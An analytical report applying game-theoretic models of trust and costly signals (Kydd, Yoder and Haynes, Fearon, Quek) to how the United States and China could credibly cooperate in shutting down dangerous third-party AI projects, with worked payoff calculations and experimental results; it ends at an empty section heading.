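# Costly signals and reassurance between AI rivals: how the United States and China could show they are sincere about policing third parties

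## The trust problem in joint policing of third-party AI projects

Joint policing of AI would mean that two rival governments, the United States and China, each act under a shared understanding to stop or limit dangerous AI projects outside their own control. The two have begun official talks on AI risk, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says they must work together on it while continuing to compete, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Joint policing would be a much larger undertaking than talks, and each government would have to decide whether to trust the other to do its part.

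International relations scholars studied this kind of doubt long before it applied to AI. They ask how a state can show a rival that its intentions are good when a state with bad intentions would also benefit from seeming well-intentioned. The usual answer is that words do little, and that the state has to do something an ill-intentioned state would lose too much by imitating.

### Third-party projects and the shared interest in stopping some of them

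A third-party project is an AI development effort that neither rival government runs, either itself or through a company it directly controls. Examples include projects run by other states, criminal groups and independent developers. A private firm in California or Hangzhou is harder to classify, because it obeys its government's laws but does not necessarily take its orders. Each government also has an interest in calling its own firms respectable and the other's dangerous.

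Most third-party projects would trouble nobody, so the case for a shared interest in policing them rests on the few that could do great harm. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) gives several accounts of that harm. In its chapter on nuclear weapons, the political scientist James Fearon expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches or beats people across most important tasks) to leave the nuclear balance between great powers much as it is, since neither side could count on destroying the other's arsenal in a first strike. He worries more that AGI could let individuals and small groups build biological, chemical and radiological weapons, or run campaigns of mass subversion. If he is right, fear of retaliation will continue to deter Washington and Beijing from attacking each other, but it will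 do little to deter a group that has no territory to retaliate against.

Rivals have acted on an interest like this before. During the Cold War the United States worked to keep other countries, including its own allies, from getting the bomb, and it often cooperated with the Soviet Union to do so. Dalton (2026) judges the effort remarkably effective: Italy and Sweden explored bomb programmes and shelved them, while Israel, India and Pakistan went ahead. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman call the superpowers' cooperation collusion. According to the summary of their work in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux 2017), the two governments colluded partly to share the cost of enforcement and partly so that neither could exploit the other.

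Vaynman has since proposed, with Tristan Volpe, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce common standards for telling military AI from civilian AI. The cartel's aim differs from stopping third-party projects, but it too would need members willing to enforce. Vaynman and Volpe's argument suggests that cooperation would be harder than it was for the nuclear powers, because nuclear programmes need distinctive facilities that outsiders can observe. Civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so checking on them would mean prying into a state's military and economic secrets. A government may therefore be unable to confirm directly that its partner is really shutting projects down.

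### What joint policing asks of each government

The basic act of joint policing is an interdiction, a step that stops a third party, such as seizing its chips, cutting off its computing power or shutting down its operation. Each interdiction uses up investigators' time, intelligence sources and diplomatic goodwill, which a state could not recover if its partner turned out to be doing nothing.

Some interdictions would also target projects in countries friendly to one of the rivals, such as a state that buys American weapons or one that borrows from Chinese banks. This would be awkward for the patron, which may have both the best access to the project and the most to lose by using that access.

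Each government also risks having its restraint exploited by the other. Suppose Washington cuts off the computing power that a developer in a friendly country rents, on the understanding that Beijing will do the same to a comparable developer in a country close to China. If Beijing does not, the world has one fewer dangerous project, but the remaining one belongs to China's friend, America's friend is angry, and whatever market or military advantage the two developers were pursuing goes to China's side. Beijing has as much reason to worry that Washington could do the same.

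### Trust, reassurance and costly signals

In this theory, a partner is sincere if it prefers mutual enforcement to exploiting the other's enforcement, and insincere if it would rather exploit the other's cooperation than return it. Scholars often call the first type "benign" or "security-seeking" and the second "hostile" or "greedy", words that suggest a judgement on a state's whole character. For joint policing, it is enough to know whether a state would return its partner's cooperation. A government could be bitterly at odds with its rival over Taiwan and still be a sincere partner against criminal groups.

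The political scientist Andrew Kydd treats trust as the probability that one state assigns to the other being a sincere partner. Wheeler (2008) quotes him as defining it as a belief that the other side prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting one's own. Wheeler doubts that this captures trust. Following the philosopher Martin Hollis, he argues that real trust requires people who will forgo their own advantage, which a purely self-interested actor never does. This objection has force for friendships and perhaps for long alliances. But a government deciding whether to send its agents against a third party's data centre mostly needs a forecast of its partner's conduct. Kydd's definition provides one, and it can be used in calculations.

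Reassurance is action meant to convince another state that one's goals are compatible with its own. A costly signal is an action that reveals intentions because an insincere state would find it too costly to copy. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that the cost has to fall on the dishonest sender but need not fall on the honest one. For example, a pledge that is costly to break costs nothing to a state that means to keep it. But costs come in several kinds, and the signals available to a reassuring state usually burden honest senders too.

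Reassurance differs from signalling resolve, in which a state tries to show that it will fight over something unless it gets its way. Yoder points out that a state signalling resolve has reason to exaggerate how far its goals conflict with its rival's, since a more determined opponent wins larger concessions, while a state offering reassurance has reason to hide the conflict. A threat to sanction any country that shelters a dangerous project is some evidence of resolve, but it is no evidence that the threatening state would shut down a project run by its own friends.

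The two kinds of message often appear together. In a November 2026 television interview, Bessent presented an agreement with China on keeping humans in charge of military AI decisions and also defended tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A listener in Beijing could reasonably have focused on either message.

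Yoder sets out three conditions under which states try to reassure each other, and they fit joint policing fairly well. First, the receiver must be unsure of the sender's goals. Second, the two states' goals must not be so far apart that the sender would rather take what it wants now and accept the opposition that follows. Third, the receiver must be able to protect itself in some way that hurts the sender, because otherwise the sender gains nothing by reassuring it. Washington can tighten chip controls or withhold its help against third parties that threaten China, and Beijing can withhold help in turn. The second condition is doubtful, because either government might see little point in reassurance if it came to think that a lead in AI would settle the rivalry for good.

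### Three insincere partners

In the formal theory, an insincere partner is a single type. In joint policing, such a partner could behave in at least three ways, and a signal that exposes one may miss another. The classification below is this report's own, though each kind of behavior has some support in the historical or theoretical literature.

One kind of insincere partner is the shielder, which enforces against projects it has no stake in and protects its own clients. The nuclear record shows how easily this happens. Reviewers in the forum that Maddux introduces note that Washington went easier on allies it valued. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense under President Carter, said of American objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being". The historian Leopoldo Nuti, in the same forum, concludes that both the White House and the Kremlin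 put strategic priorities ahead of non-proliferation when the two conflicted. Yet it would be odd to call the United States an insincere partner in non-proliferation on this evidence, given how hard it pressed other friends. A single spared project cannot show whether a government is a shielder, which makes an exception whenever the client matters, or a sincere state that made one under pressure.

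The free-rider wants dangerous projects stopped but leaves the work to its partner, which it expects will probably stop them anyway. Yoder argues that this pattern is common in international order. When a strong state can supply a public good alone, weaker states have good reason to let it, even if they share its aims. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Britain could not easily tell whether the protectionist United States shared its preference for open trade or would overturn the system once it was strong enough. Yoder would class some free-riders as states with compatible goals, which may take up the work later as their power grows. That may matter little to a partner doing all the work, and by the definition used above these states are insincere for as long as they prefer the other side's enforcement to doing their own share.

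The harvester does its share of the policing, but uses the cooperation to gather intelligence or gain a lead. Joint operations reveal how a partner traces chips, which networks it watches and how quickly it can act. In an interdiction, whoever arrives first can also get the target's engineers, hardware or model files. The harvester is harder to spot than the shielder or the free-rider because its enforcement record looks excellent. A state might behave this way because, in Yoder's account of rising powers, a state with incompatible goals does better to cooperate while it is still weak, avoiding opposition and gaining power from the cooperation.

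### The one-round game

For the simplest case, Kydd's model of the security dilemma gives the exact level of trust a sincere state needs before it should act. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) gives a set of payoffs for this case. Two states simultaneously choose whether to cooperate, here by enforcing against third parties, or to defect, here by holding back while the other enforces. Each knows whether it is sincere itself but can only guess whether the other is.

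| What happens | Payoff to a sincere state | Payoff to an insincere state |
|---|---|---|
| Both enforce | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back while the other enforces | 1 | 2 |
| Neither enforces | 0 | 0 |
| It enforces while the other holds back | −1 | −1 |

Only the top two rows differ. The insincere state does best by holding back, whether or not its partner enforces. It gets 2 instead of 1 if the partner enforces, and 0 instead of −1 if the partner does not. Its preferences are those of a player in a prisoner's dilemma. A sincere state wants to match its partner, enforcing if the partner enforces and holding back if it does not, as in a stag hunt.

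Sincere and insincere governments both prefer mutual enforcement to none. An insincere government may want dangerous third-party projects gone, and may be telling the truth when it says so. But its speeches do not help its partner tell which type it is, because a sincere government would make the same ones.

Now let *t* stand for a sincere state's trust, the probability that its partner is sincere too. Assume for the moment that a sincere partner will enforce and an insincere one will hold back. The expected payoffs are then:

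- from enforcing: 2*t* − 1(1 − *t*) = 3*t* − 1
- from holding back: 1*t* + 0(1 − *t*) = *t*

Enforcing is at least as good when 3*t* − 1 ≥ *t*, or *t* ≥ 0.5. A sincere state should cooperate only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that its partner is sincere.

Two governments that both want enforcement can fail to enforce even if neither makes a mistake or lies. Suppose each is sincere but puts the chance that the other is sincere at 40 per cent. Enforcing is then worth 0.2 to each of them and holding back is worth 0.4, so both hold back. Each gets 0 instead of the 2 it would have got if both had enforced, and the third-party projects continue.

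The problem is somewhat worse than the threshold suggests, because a sincere partner may have doubts of its own. A state needs at least an even chance that its partner will act. If Washington is 60 per cent sure that Beijing is sincere, but thinks a sincere Beijing has only an 80 per cent chance of overcoming its suspicions, the chance of Chinese enforcement is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 per cent, and Washington should hold back. So each government has to convince the other that it is sincere and that it believes the other is sincere too.

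The 0.5 threshold depends on the payoffs assumed here, and nobody has measured what joint policing would be worth to either government. In general, the threshold is the loss from enforcing alone (compared with neither side enforcing), divided by the sum of that loss and the sincere state's gain from joining in rather than exploiting. Both quantities are 1 here, so the threshold is 0.5. If enforcing alone had a payoff of −3, perhaps because the rival would pick up an abandoned client and a lasting technical lead, the threshold would rise to 0.75. If unpoliced projects became dangerous enough to lower the payoff of mutual inaction from 0 to −0.5, the threshold would fall to one third.

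If the danger is so great that inaction by both states is worse than acting alone, a sincere state should enforce whether or not it trusts its partner. But this is ideal for a free-rider, which knows the other state will enforce anyway. Governments that believe third-party AI could be catastrophic may be closer to this case than to the one in the table, at least for the worst projects.

### The claim that intentions are unknowable

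Offensive realists, a school of international relations theorists, deny that trust between states could ever be high enough to rely on. They hold that because states have no government above them, they must assume the worst of one another and compete for power. Rosato (2015), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour reliably shows what it intends.

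Rosato's *International Security* policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, argues that the possible sources of knowledge about a state's intentions are unreliable. A handful of officials know its plans, and they have reason to hide them or lie. Its ideology and form of government are poor guides, since democracies have fought other liberal powers and their leaders can get around a peaceful public. Its conduct is also a poor guide, because great powers seldom disarm enough to prove their intentions and can break the rules of the institutions they join. Even if a rival reads a state's current intentions correctly, they may change with its leaders or circumstances. In a later book, Rosato examines cases that others cite as examples of great-power trust, including the "great rapprochement" between Britain and the United States and the superpowers' relations at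 the end of the Cold War, and finds mistrust and jockeying for advantage in all of them.

Much of this is hard to dispute, and it applies to AI nearly as well. A promise made in 2027 to police third parties would do little to bind anyone in 2032. But Rosato is writing about plans to threaten or use force, where a state that guesses wrong could lose its independence. Whether a rival will help shut down a criminal group's servers is a narrower question, and a wrong guess does less damage, unless the project would itself tip the military balance.

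The disagreement is mostly about how much certainty a state needs. Rosato shows that great powers cannot be confident about each other, but in the one-round game a sincere state needs only even odds, which is far short of confidence. A state that acts on worst-case assumptions behaves as if *t* were zero whatever the evidence. If it is 90 per cent sure of its partner, it can expect 1.7 from enforcing and 0.9 from holding back, so refusing on principle lowers its expected payoff by 0.8. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, who reply to Rosato in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2016), are on the more hopeful side of this debate. Yoder and Haynes describe that side as holding that a gamble on cooperation can be less risky than a refusal that guarantees a spiral of hostility with a state that may have meant no harm.

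The harm caution can do depends on whether the other side is greedy or insecure. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, notes that the standard advice for dealing with a greedy state is to deter it by building up military advantages and showing resolve. Against an insecure state, the same measures can confirm the fears that made it dangerous, a problem scholars call the security dilemma. In joint policing, the equivalent mistake would be to withhold enforcement when the partner was ready to do its share, which would teach it that sharing the work was pointless.

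Offensive realism may still describe how people behave, even if it gives poor advice. Yoder and Haynes tested this in a laboratory with 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates, who played a two-round version of the game for small sums of money. The opening round let players show they were sincere before the main round. Players knew the odds that their partner was sincere, which were one in three, one in two or two in three. With the best odds and the opening stakes that worked best, only 54 per cent of sincere pairs cooperated. With the worst odds, between 60 and 80 per cent of sincere pairs failed to cooperate at middling opening stakes, although the theory predicts that they should have cooperated at one or more of those levels.

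Some of this was excessive suspicion. Among sincere players for whom opening with cooperation was the better bet, those who cooperated guessed their partner's type correctly 79 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who defected. The players were students with a dollar at stake, and Yoder and Haynes allow that experienced officials might reason better. Until there is evidence that they do, a government planning joint policing should expect a sincere partner to need odds noticeably better than even before it acts.

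## Setting the size of the first cooperative step

In the one-round game, two sincere governments can both refuse to police third parties because neither trusts the other enough to go first. A smaller round of cooperation beforehand might help. Each government would risk a little, see what the other did, and then decide whether to risk more. The size of that first risk is hard to choose, because it must be large enough to deter an insincere government but small enough that a sincere one will accept it.

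Kydd analyzed this problem formally in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and developed the analysis in a book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). His main result is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are willing to run greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy players are. In *Overcoming Mistrust* (2000), he showed that small opening gestures can also build trust among more than two players, which would matter if other states joined the policing.

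### Kydd's two-round model

The model has two rounds. The second, main round is the one-round game already described. The first is the same game with every payoff multiplied by α, the stakes of the first step. If α is 0.2, a sincere state gains 0.4 instead of 2 from mutual enforcement in the first round, and loses 0.2 instead of 1 if it enforces alone. Both states move at the same time in the first round. Each then sees what the other did, revises its trust and moves again in the main round.

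In Yoder and Haynes's model, an insincere state always holds back in the main round because no later round follows. It may still enforce in the first round to win its partner's confidence. The model has four possible outcomes, depending on how much the states trust each other at the start and how large the first step is.

If trust is fairly high and the first step is small, sincere and insincere states both enforce at first. A sincere state therefore learns nothing about its partner, but it already thought its partner was at least as likely to be sincere as not, so it enforces in the main round too. The insincere state accepts a small loss early on for a chance to exploit its partner when more is at stake.

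If trust is low and the first step is large, nobody enforces in either round. Sincere states would like to enforce, but the risk in the first round is too great for them. Offensive realists expect this outcome almost everywhere.

When trust is low and the first step is small, insincere states bluff some of the time in equilibrium, and sincere states respond to cooperation by enforcing some of the time. If every insincere state bluffed, cooperation would reveal nothing about a partner's sincerity. Sincere states would still think their partner was probably insincere and would hold back in the main round, leaving bluffers nothing to exploit. If no insincere state bluffed, sincere states would believe any partner that cooperated, and an insincere state would gain by bluffing.

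When trust is low and the first step is medium-sized, only sincere states enforce in the first round. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium. Each sincere state then knows whether its partner is sincere, and two sincere states go on to cooperate fully.

The model has one more equilibrium, which Kydd sets aside, as do Yoder and Haynes. If each state expects the other to hold back in both rounds whatever happens, neither gains by moving first, regardless of the level of trust or the size of the step. All three scholars consider it unrealistic that sufficiently trusting states would settle on an outcome that is worse for both. That is a reasonable modelling choice, but it means the model shows only when reassurance can work. The two governments would still have to expect each other to try it.

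### How large the step should be

The payoffs determine what size of first step separates the types. The derivation below is this report's own, and it agrees with the predictions that Yoder and Haynes list for the values they tested. It assumes that trust, *t*, is the same on both sides and below 0.5, because above that level a sincere state would enforce without any first step.

Suppose sincere states enforce in the first round, insincere states do not, and a sincere state enforces in the main round only if both sides enforced in the first. This pattern is stable if neither type would do better by switching.

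An insincere state that enforces in the first round loses α compared with holding back, whoever its partner is. Against a sincere partner it gets α instead of 2α, and against an insincere partner it gets −α instead of 0. In return, a sincere partner will trust it and enforce in the main round, where it can exploit that partner for a payoff of 2. Its partner is sincere with probability *t*, so the bluff earns it 2*t* on average. It will not bluff if the cost is at least as large as the reward:

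α ≥ 2*t*

A sincere state can expect the same reward from enforcing first. If its partner is also sincere, they will enforce together in the main round, which is worth 2 to it, so the average is again 2*t*. But enforcing first costs it less. Against an insincere partner it loses α, as the insincere state would, but against a sincere partner it gains α, because it gets 2α from enforcing together instead of α from exploiting. Its average cost is α(1 − *t*) − α*t*, or α(1 − 2*t*). It takes the risk if α(1 − 2*t*) ≤ 2*t*, which means:

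α ≤ 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*)

The first step separates the types if α lies between these two limits.

| Trust (*t*) | Smallest step that deters bluffing | Largest step a sincere state will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 4.00 |

Figures above 1 mean that a sincere state would accept an opening round with more at stake than the main one. A first step would normally be smaller than that, so the upper limit hardly matters at higher levels of trust.

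For example, when *t* = 0.2 and α = 0.5, a sincere state can expect a payoff of 0.2 over both rounds if it enforces at the start and 0.1 if it holds back, so it enforces. An insincere state can expect 0.1 from enforcing and 0.2 from holding back, so it holds back. If the sincere state had skipped the first step and enforced in the main round, its expected payoff there would have been −0.4.

As trust (*t*) falls, the range of usable steps moves down and narrows sharply, leaving less room for error. The width of the range is 4*t*²/(1 − 2*t*), so halving *t* from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces the width to less than a quarter, from 0.05 to about 0.01.

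In this model, deeper distrust calls for a smaller gesture because the distrust is mutual. An insincere state that thinks its partner is probably insincere too has little hope of exploiting it in the main round, so having to make even a small sacrifice is enough to stop it from bluffing.

When trust is unequal, each state's range depends on its own trust in the other. Yoder and Haynes note that, according to Kydd, unequal trust does not change the model's main conclusions, but it does change the sizes. If Washington puts the chance that Beijing is sincere at 0.1 and Beijing puts the chance that Washington is sincere at 0.2, Washington should risk 0.20 to 0.25 of its main stake and Beijing 0.40 to 0.67. These ranges do not overlap, so if both states risked the same share, at least one would be risking the wrong amount.

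The range also depends on the payoff from enforcing alone. If that payoff were −3 for both types instead of −1, the range at *t* = 0.2 would fall and narrow from 0.40–0.67 to about 0.15–0.18. Being exploited would hurt more, so a smaller step would deter bluffers, but sincere states would also be unwilling to take large steps.

### A first step in enforcement terms

The stakes of a first step are what each side could gain or lose by it, and the number of raids or seizures is only a rough measure of them. In a hypothetical case, Washington and Beijing are negotiating an agreement to cut off ten equally important foreign AI developers that both consider dangerous. Five rent computing power in countries friendly to the United States and five in countries friendly to China, and each government would deal with the five on its own side. A first step worth a fifth of the main commitment would be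 a trial in which each government permanently cuts off one more developer of the same kind, beyond the ten, in a country friendly to it.

Taking down the servers of a criminal group that neither government protects would be too small a first step. Both governments would want the group gone, so an insincere one would take part as readily as a sincere one. A government that shields its own clients but enforces against everyone else would have an excellent record at this point.

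A first step that required each government to cut off a developer backed by a close ally's defence ministry would probably be too large. Although each government would cut off only one developer, the damage to its alliance might exceed the burden of the whole main agreement. A sincere government that thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its rival is sincere would refuse, and the rival might wrongly take the refusal as proof of bad faith.

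A step must also involve a whole number of developers. If the main agreement covers five on each side and trust is 0.2, a trial with two or three on each side fits the range, at 0.4 or 0.6 of the main commitment. If trust is 0.1, one developer is just enough to deter a bluffer and two are too many. If the main agreement covered six on each side, no whole number would work at a trust of 0.1, because one developer (0.17 of the main commitment) would be too few and two (0.33) would be too many. The governments could try to adjust the size in other ways, such as cutting a developer off for six months. But a temporary suspension is easier for an insincere government to accept, so it is a weaker signal than its length suggests.

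In the model, an insincere state always prefers holding back to enforcing. This is true of the free-rider, and of the shielder when its own clients are the target. But the harvester, which cooperates to collect intelligence or technology, may gain more from a joint operation than from staying out. A larger first step would only give it more to collect. In that case Kydd's condition fails, because the untrustworthy state is at least as willing to cooperate as the trustworthy one, and no value of α will separate them.

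### The game in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes ran 18 laboratory sessions at Purdue University, of 24 to 43 games each, and collected 8,046 observations. In each game the computer paired two players at random and assigned each a type. The experiment varied the three levels of trust and six values of the opening stakes: 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 and 2. Main-round payoffs were 0, 33 cents, 67 cents or a dollar, spaced like the payoffs −1, 0, 1 and 2 in the one-round game.

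After the first round, each player learned what their partner had done. They then guessed the partner's type, earning 50 cents if they were right, and rated their confidence in the guess from 50 to 100 per cent. This let Yoder and Haynes measure trust as well as behaviour.

The conditions were chosen to favour cooperation, so that a failure would count heavily against the theory. In 17 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, the model predicts that sincere players will cooperate in the first round. In 14 of them, it predicts that every sincere pair will also cooperate in the main round.

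Intermediate stakes did work best. Averaged over all levels of trust, sincere pairs cooperated in the main round most often when the first round's stakes were 0.6 times the main round's, and least often at the two extremes, 0.2 and 2. The reasons were roughly those in the model. As the opening stakes rose from 0.2 to 0.4, insincere players became much less willing to cooperate. Sincere players cooperated about equally often at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and less often above that.

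Cooperation in the first round was therefore better evidence of sincerity when more was at stake. Sincere players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves when α was 0.2, but nearly 85 per cent when it was 2. The higher the stakes, the more players' trust rose after they saw a partner cooperate, and the more often sincere players cooperated in the main round after both sides had cooperated in the first.

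Players cooperated much less than predicted. Even at the best opening stakes, only a little over 40 per cent of sincere pairs cooperated in the main round, across all levels of trust. In conditions where a rational sincere player should have cooperated in the first round, sincere players defected 43.4 per cent of the time, which cost them money. With a two-in-three chance of a sincere partner and α at 0.6, a sincere player could expect 91 cents from opening with cooperation and 65 cents from defecting, given how the other players actually behaved.

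Some of the defectors seem to have interpreted their partner's cooperation too pessimistically. Yoder and Haynes looked at how sincere players who should have cooperated in the first round reacted when their partner did so. Those who had cooperated themselves raised their trust by 0.254 on average, while those who had defected raised it by only 0.189. The defectors were also worse at guessing.

Prior trust also made a difference in the laboratory, although Kydd's model implies that it should not if the first step is the right size. Sincere players became less willing to open with cooperation as the odds of a sincere partner fell. The many failures at odds of one in three included games with α at 0.8 and 1, where the model predicts that every sincere pair will succeed. In preliminary trials at the same odds, the most successful opening stakes were lower than predicted. This suggests choosing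 a step near the bottom of the calculated range, though the evidence is thin.

When the odds that a partner is sincere are two in three, the model predicts that everyone will cooperate in the first round unless its stakes are very high, and that every sincere pair will then succeed. Intermediate stakes should therefore have no advantage, yet they still had one in play. The players behaved as though they trusted each other less than the odds justified, and the signal was useful even where the model predicted it would be unnecessary.

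Officials might not play the game as the students did. Yoder and Haynes cite earlier research in which undergraduates and military officers made different choices and handled information differently, though they doubt that it applies well to an abstract game. They argue that if students are less rational than policymakers, it is impressive that the students moved in the direction the model predicts, and policymakers probably would too. By the same argument, officials might make fewer of the students' mistakes. But many of the students were majors in a highly ranked economics programme, and Yoder and Haynes see no obvious reason to think that officials would do much better. Practice did not help either, as the students' behaviour changed little over a session.

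The students also had the advantage of knowing exactly how likely their partner was to be sincere, what was at stake in each round, and what the partner's first move was. A government would have to estimate all of these. The students could not talk to each other, though, as diplomats can. The experiment is good evidence that middling first steps work best, but weak evidence for how often two governments would succeed.

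### Whether there is a minimum level of trust

In a passage from his 2005 book that Yoder and Haynes quote, Kydd claims that two sincere states can always find a way to reassure each other and cooperate, "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". The arithmetic above supports this claim, because 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*) is larger than 2*t* as long as trust is above zero. There is therefore always a step size that a sincere state would take and an insincere one would not.

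Other two-round models of the same problem do have a minimum level of trust. Below it, sincere states hold back in the first round, learn nothing about each other, and hold back again in the main round. The results differ because Kydd allows the first round to be as small as the players need, while the other models give both rounds the same stakes.

With α set to 1 in the formula for the largest step, a sincere state enforces in the first round only if *t* is at least 0.25. If *t* is lower, the state would need a smaller first step, which the model does not include. If enforcing alone had a payoff of −3, the minimum *t* would be 0.5.

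Whether rivals need a minimum level of trust in practice depends on how finely they can divide their cooperation. If the smallest available step has stakes α, measured as a fraction of the main commitment, a sincere state needs trust of at least α / (2(1 + α)) to take it. That is about 0.17 for a step worth half the main commitment, about 0.08 for a fifth, and less than 0.05 for a tenth.

These numbers are low, and in theory they favour Kydd. However, enforcement against AI projects is hard to divide. A government cannot expect its rival to see cutting a third of a data centre's power as a third of a commitment. The rival can also miss or misread a small step more easily than a large one. If a cloud company in a friendly country drops a customer, Beijing may not be able to tell whether the cause was American enforcement or an unpaid bill.

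When trust is very low, the opening stakes must also be set very precisely. At *t* = 0.05, they must be between 0.10 and 0.11 of the main stakes. To do that, officials would have to know the agreement's value to each side to within about a tenth. No government could estimate that value so closely for a kind of cooperation that has never been tried.

Offensive realists such as Rosato similarly object that a cooperative gesture is nearly always either too risky for a benign state or easy enough for a hostile one to copy, and that the right conditions seldom occur. Yoder and Haynes reject this on logical grounds, because a suitable step always exists in the model. But they add that the range of suitable steps shrinks as trust falls, and they are not surprised that their low-trust players did badly. The realists are wrong that no such step exists, but they may be right that governments will not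 find it when trust is very low.

*Endogenous preferences, credible signaling, and the security dilemma* (2025) relaxes a different assumption, that a state's type never changes. In its model, cooperation can change what a partner wants, so a benign state has an extra reason to take the first risk. It may keep cooperating after an uncooperative reply, in the hope of winning the partner over. This would probably raise the largest step that a sincere state is willing to take. But the model also includes ways for two benign states to end up in conflict that Kydd's does not.

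A government that cannot find a small enough joint step can instead start with something whose value depends little on its rival's response, such as stricter rules for AI developers at home. This gives the rival less to exploit, so the minimum level of trust needed should be lower, and the first step would not need to be so small.

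## Choosing a cost that an insincere partner would not pay

A rival can learn very different things from two opening moves of the same size. Suppose Beijing spends $5 billion on an agency that traces smuggled AI chips around the world and closes the data centres that use them. A government that wanted to shield its clients could use the agency against everyone else, and one that wanted intelligence could use it to map American supply chains. Either might think the money well spent, so Washington would learn little about Beijing's sincerity from the spending.

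Suppose Beijing puts the same $5 billion in a Swiss bank that both governments trust. The bank returns the money with interest if Beijing shuts down five listed developers in countries friendly to China, and pays it to Washington if Beijing does not. A sincere government expects to get everything back, so the deposit costs it almost nothing. An insincere one would have to give up either the money or the developers it was shielding, so Washington could expect the developers to close unless they were worth more than $5 billion to Beijing.

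Yoder's general rule is that a signal becomes more credible as its net cost to a dishonest sender rises. The rule uses net cost because the benefits a harvester gets from its agency cover what it spends on it. The cost to an honest government determines whether it will send the signal at all.

### Four ways to bear a cost

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, set out the two mechanisms on which most later work relies. A leader can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or tie hands by making a public commitment that domestic audiences will punish them for breaking. In Fearon's model of a crisis, leaders never bluff with either signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands. A single action often combines the two mechanisms. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilisation costs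 money whatever happens next and also raises the chance of winning a war. Once his model allows for both effects, bluffing becomes possible.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noticed that Fearon's two types of costly signal differ both in when the cost falls and in whether it depends on what the sender does later. The sender incurs a sunk cost now, whatever it does afterward, and a tied-hands cost later, only if it breaks its word. Varying these two features separately gives four combinations, two of which the literature had not named.

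| Mechanism | When the cost falls | Does it depend on later conduct? | Example in joint policing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Washington builds a chip-tracing centre that has no other use |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Washington signs a ten-year contract, with no right to cancel, to staff the centre |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes | Beijing makes the Swiss deposit |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | Both sign a public treaty that strips a government of trade concessions if it spares a listed project |

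Quek's example of an installment cost is an American nuclear base in an allied country. Building the base is a sunk cost, but the costs of protecting it, staffing it and living with the risk of an accident continue for years. Some future costs are unavoidable, for instance because dismantling the base would cost more than keeping it. The sender can avoid others, so it may also need to tie its hands before anyone believes that it will keep bearing them.

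A bomb shelter is an example of a reducible cost because it is expensive now and pays off only if the state fights. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantánamo. Soviet intelligence also reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties, and that report was among the last to reach Khrushchev before he wrote proposing a settlement.

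A government could send a similar signal about enforcement by paying part of its cost in advance. For example, Beijing could compensate Chinese cloud companies now for the customers they would lose if it cut off a developer in a friendly country. Cutting off the developer later would then cost Beijing less, and it would have wasted the money if it never did so. This requires no bank or treaty, but Washington would have to be able to see the payments.

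States seem to prefer signals of this kind. Yoder reports that Altman and Quek (2024) found reducible costs to be far more common in international politics than pure sunk costs. Governments usually buy something they would need if they carried out their threat, and rarely spend money only to send a signal.

### Quek's experiments

Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults recruited in December 2017 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. All of them read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each person then read about one mechanism at one level of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". In the sunk-cost version, X had incurred a cost it could not recover. In the reducible version, X would recover the cost if it carried out the threat. Participants rated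 how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Average credibility (0–6) | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |

A high sunk, tied-hands or reducible cost made the threat significantly more believable than no cost. The gain from a high installment cost was not statistically significant (p = 0.147), perhaps because people discount future costs. A low cost helped only when it was reducible. For the other three mechanisms, a low-cost threat scored slightly worse than one with no cost. Those differences could be due to chance, but they fit Fearon's suggestion that a half-hearted signal can reveal a lack of resolve.

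Quek concludes that reducible costs are the only kind that work even when they are small. The table gives some reason for caution, because the four versions describe much the same threat when the cost is zero, yet their scores run from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording alone therefore changed the scores a good deal. Reducible costs started from the lowest score and finished level with tied hands, so they may have had more room to rise.

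The experiments also tested threats rather than assurances, and they measured the beliefs of ordinary Americans. Chinese or American officials may conclude something different, though Quek cites a study by Yarhi-Milo, Renshon and Kertzer in which a sample of elites reacted to costly signals much as the public did. It is harder to show that findings about threats apply to assurances. But a pledge to police third parties is like a threat, and unlike a promise not to attack, in that it commits a state to act.

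### The first applications to AI

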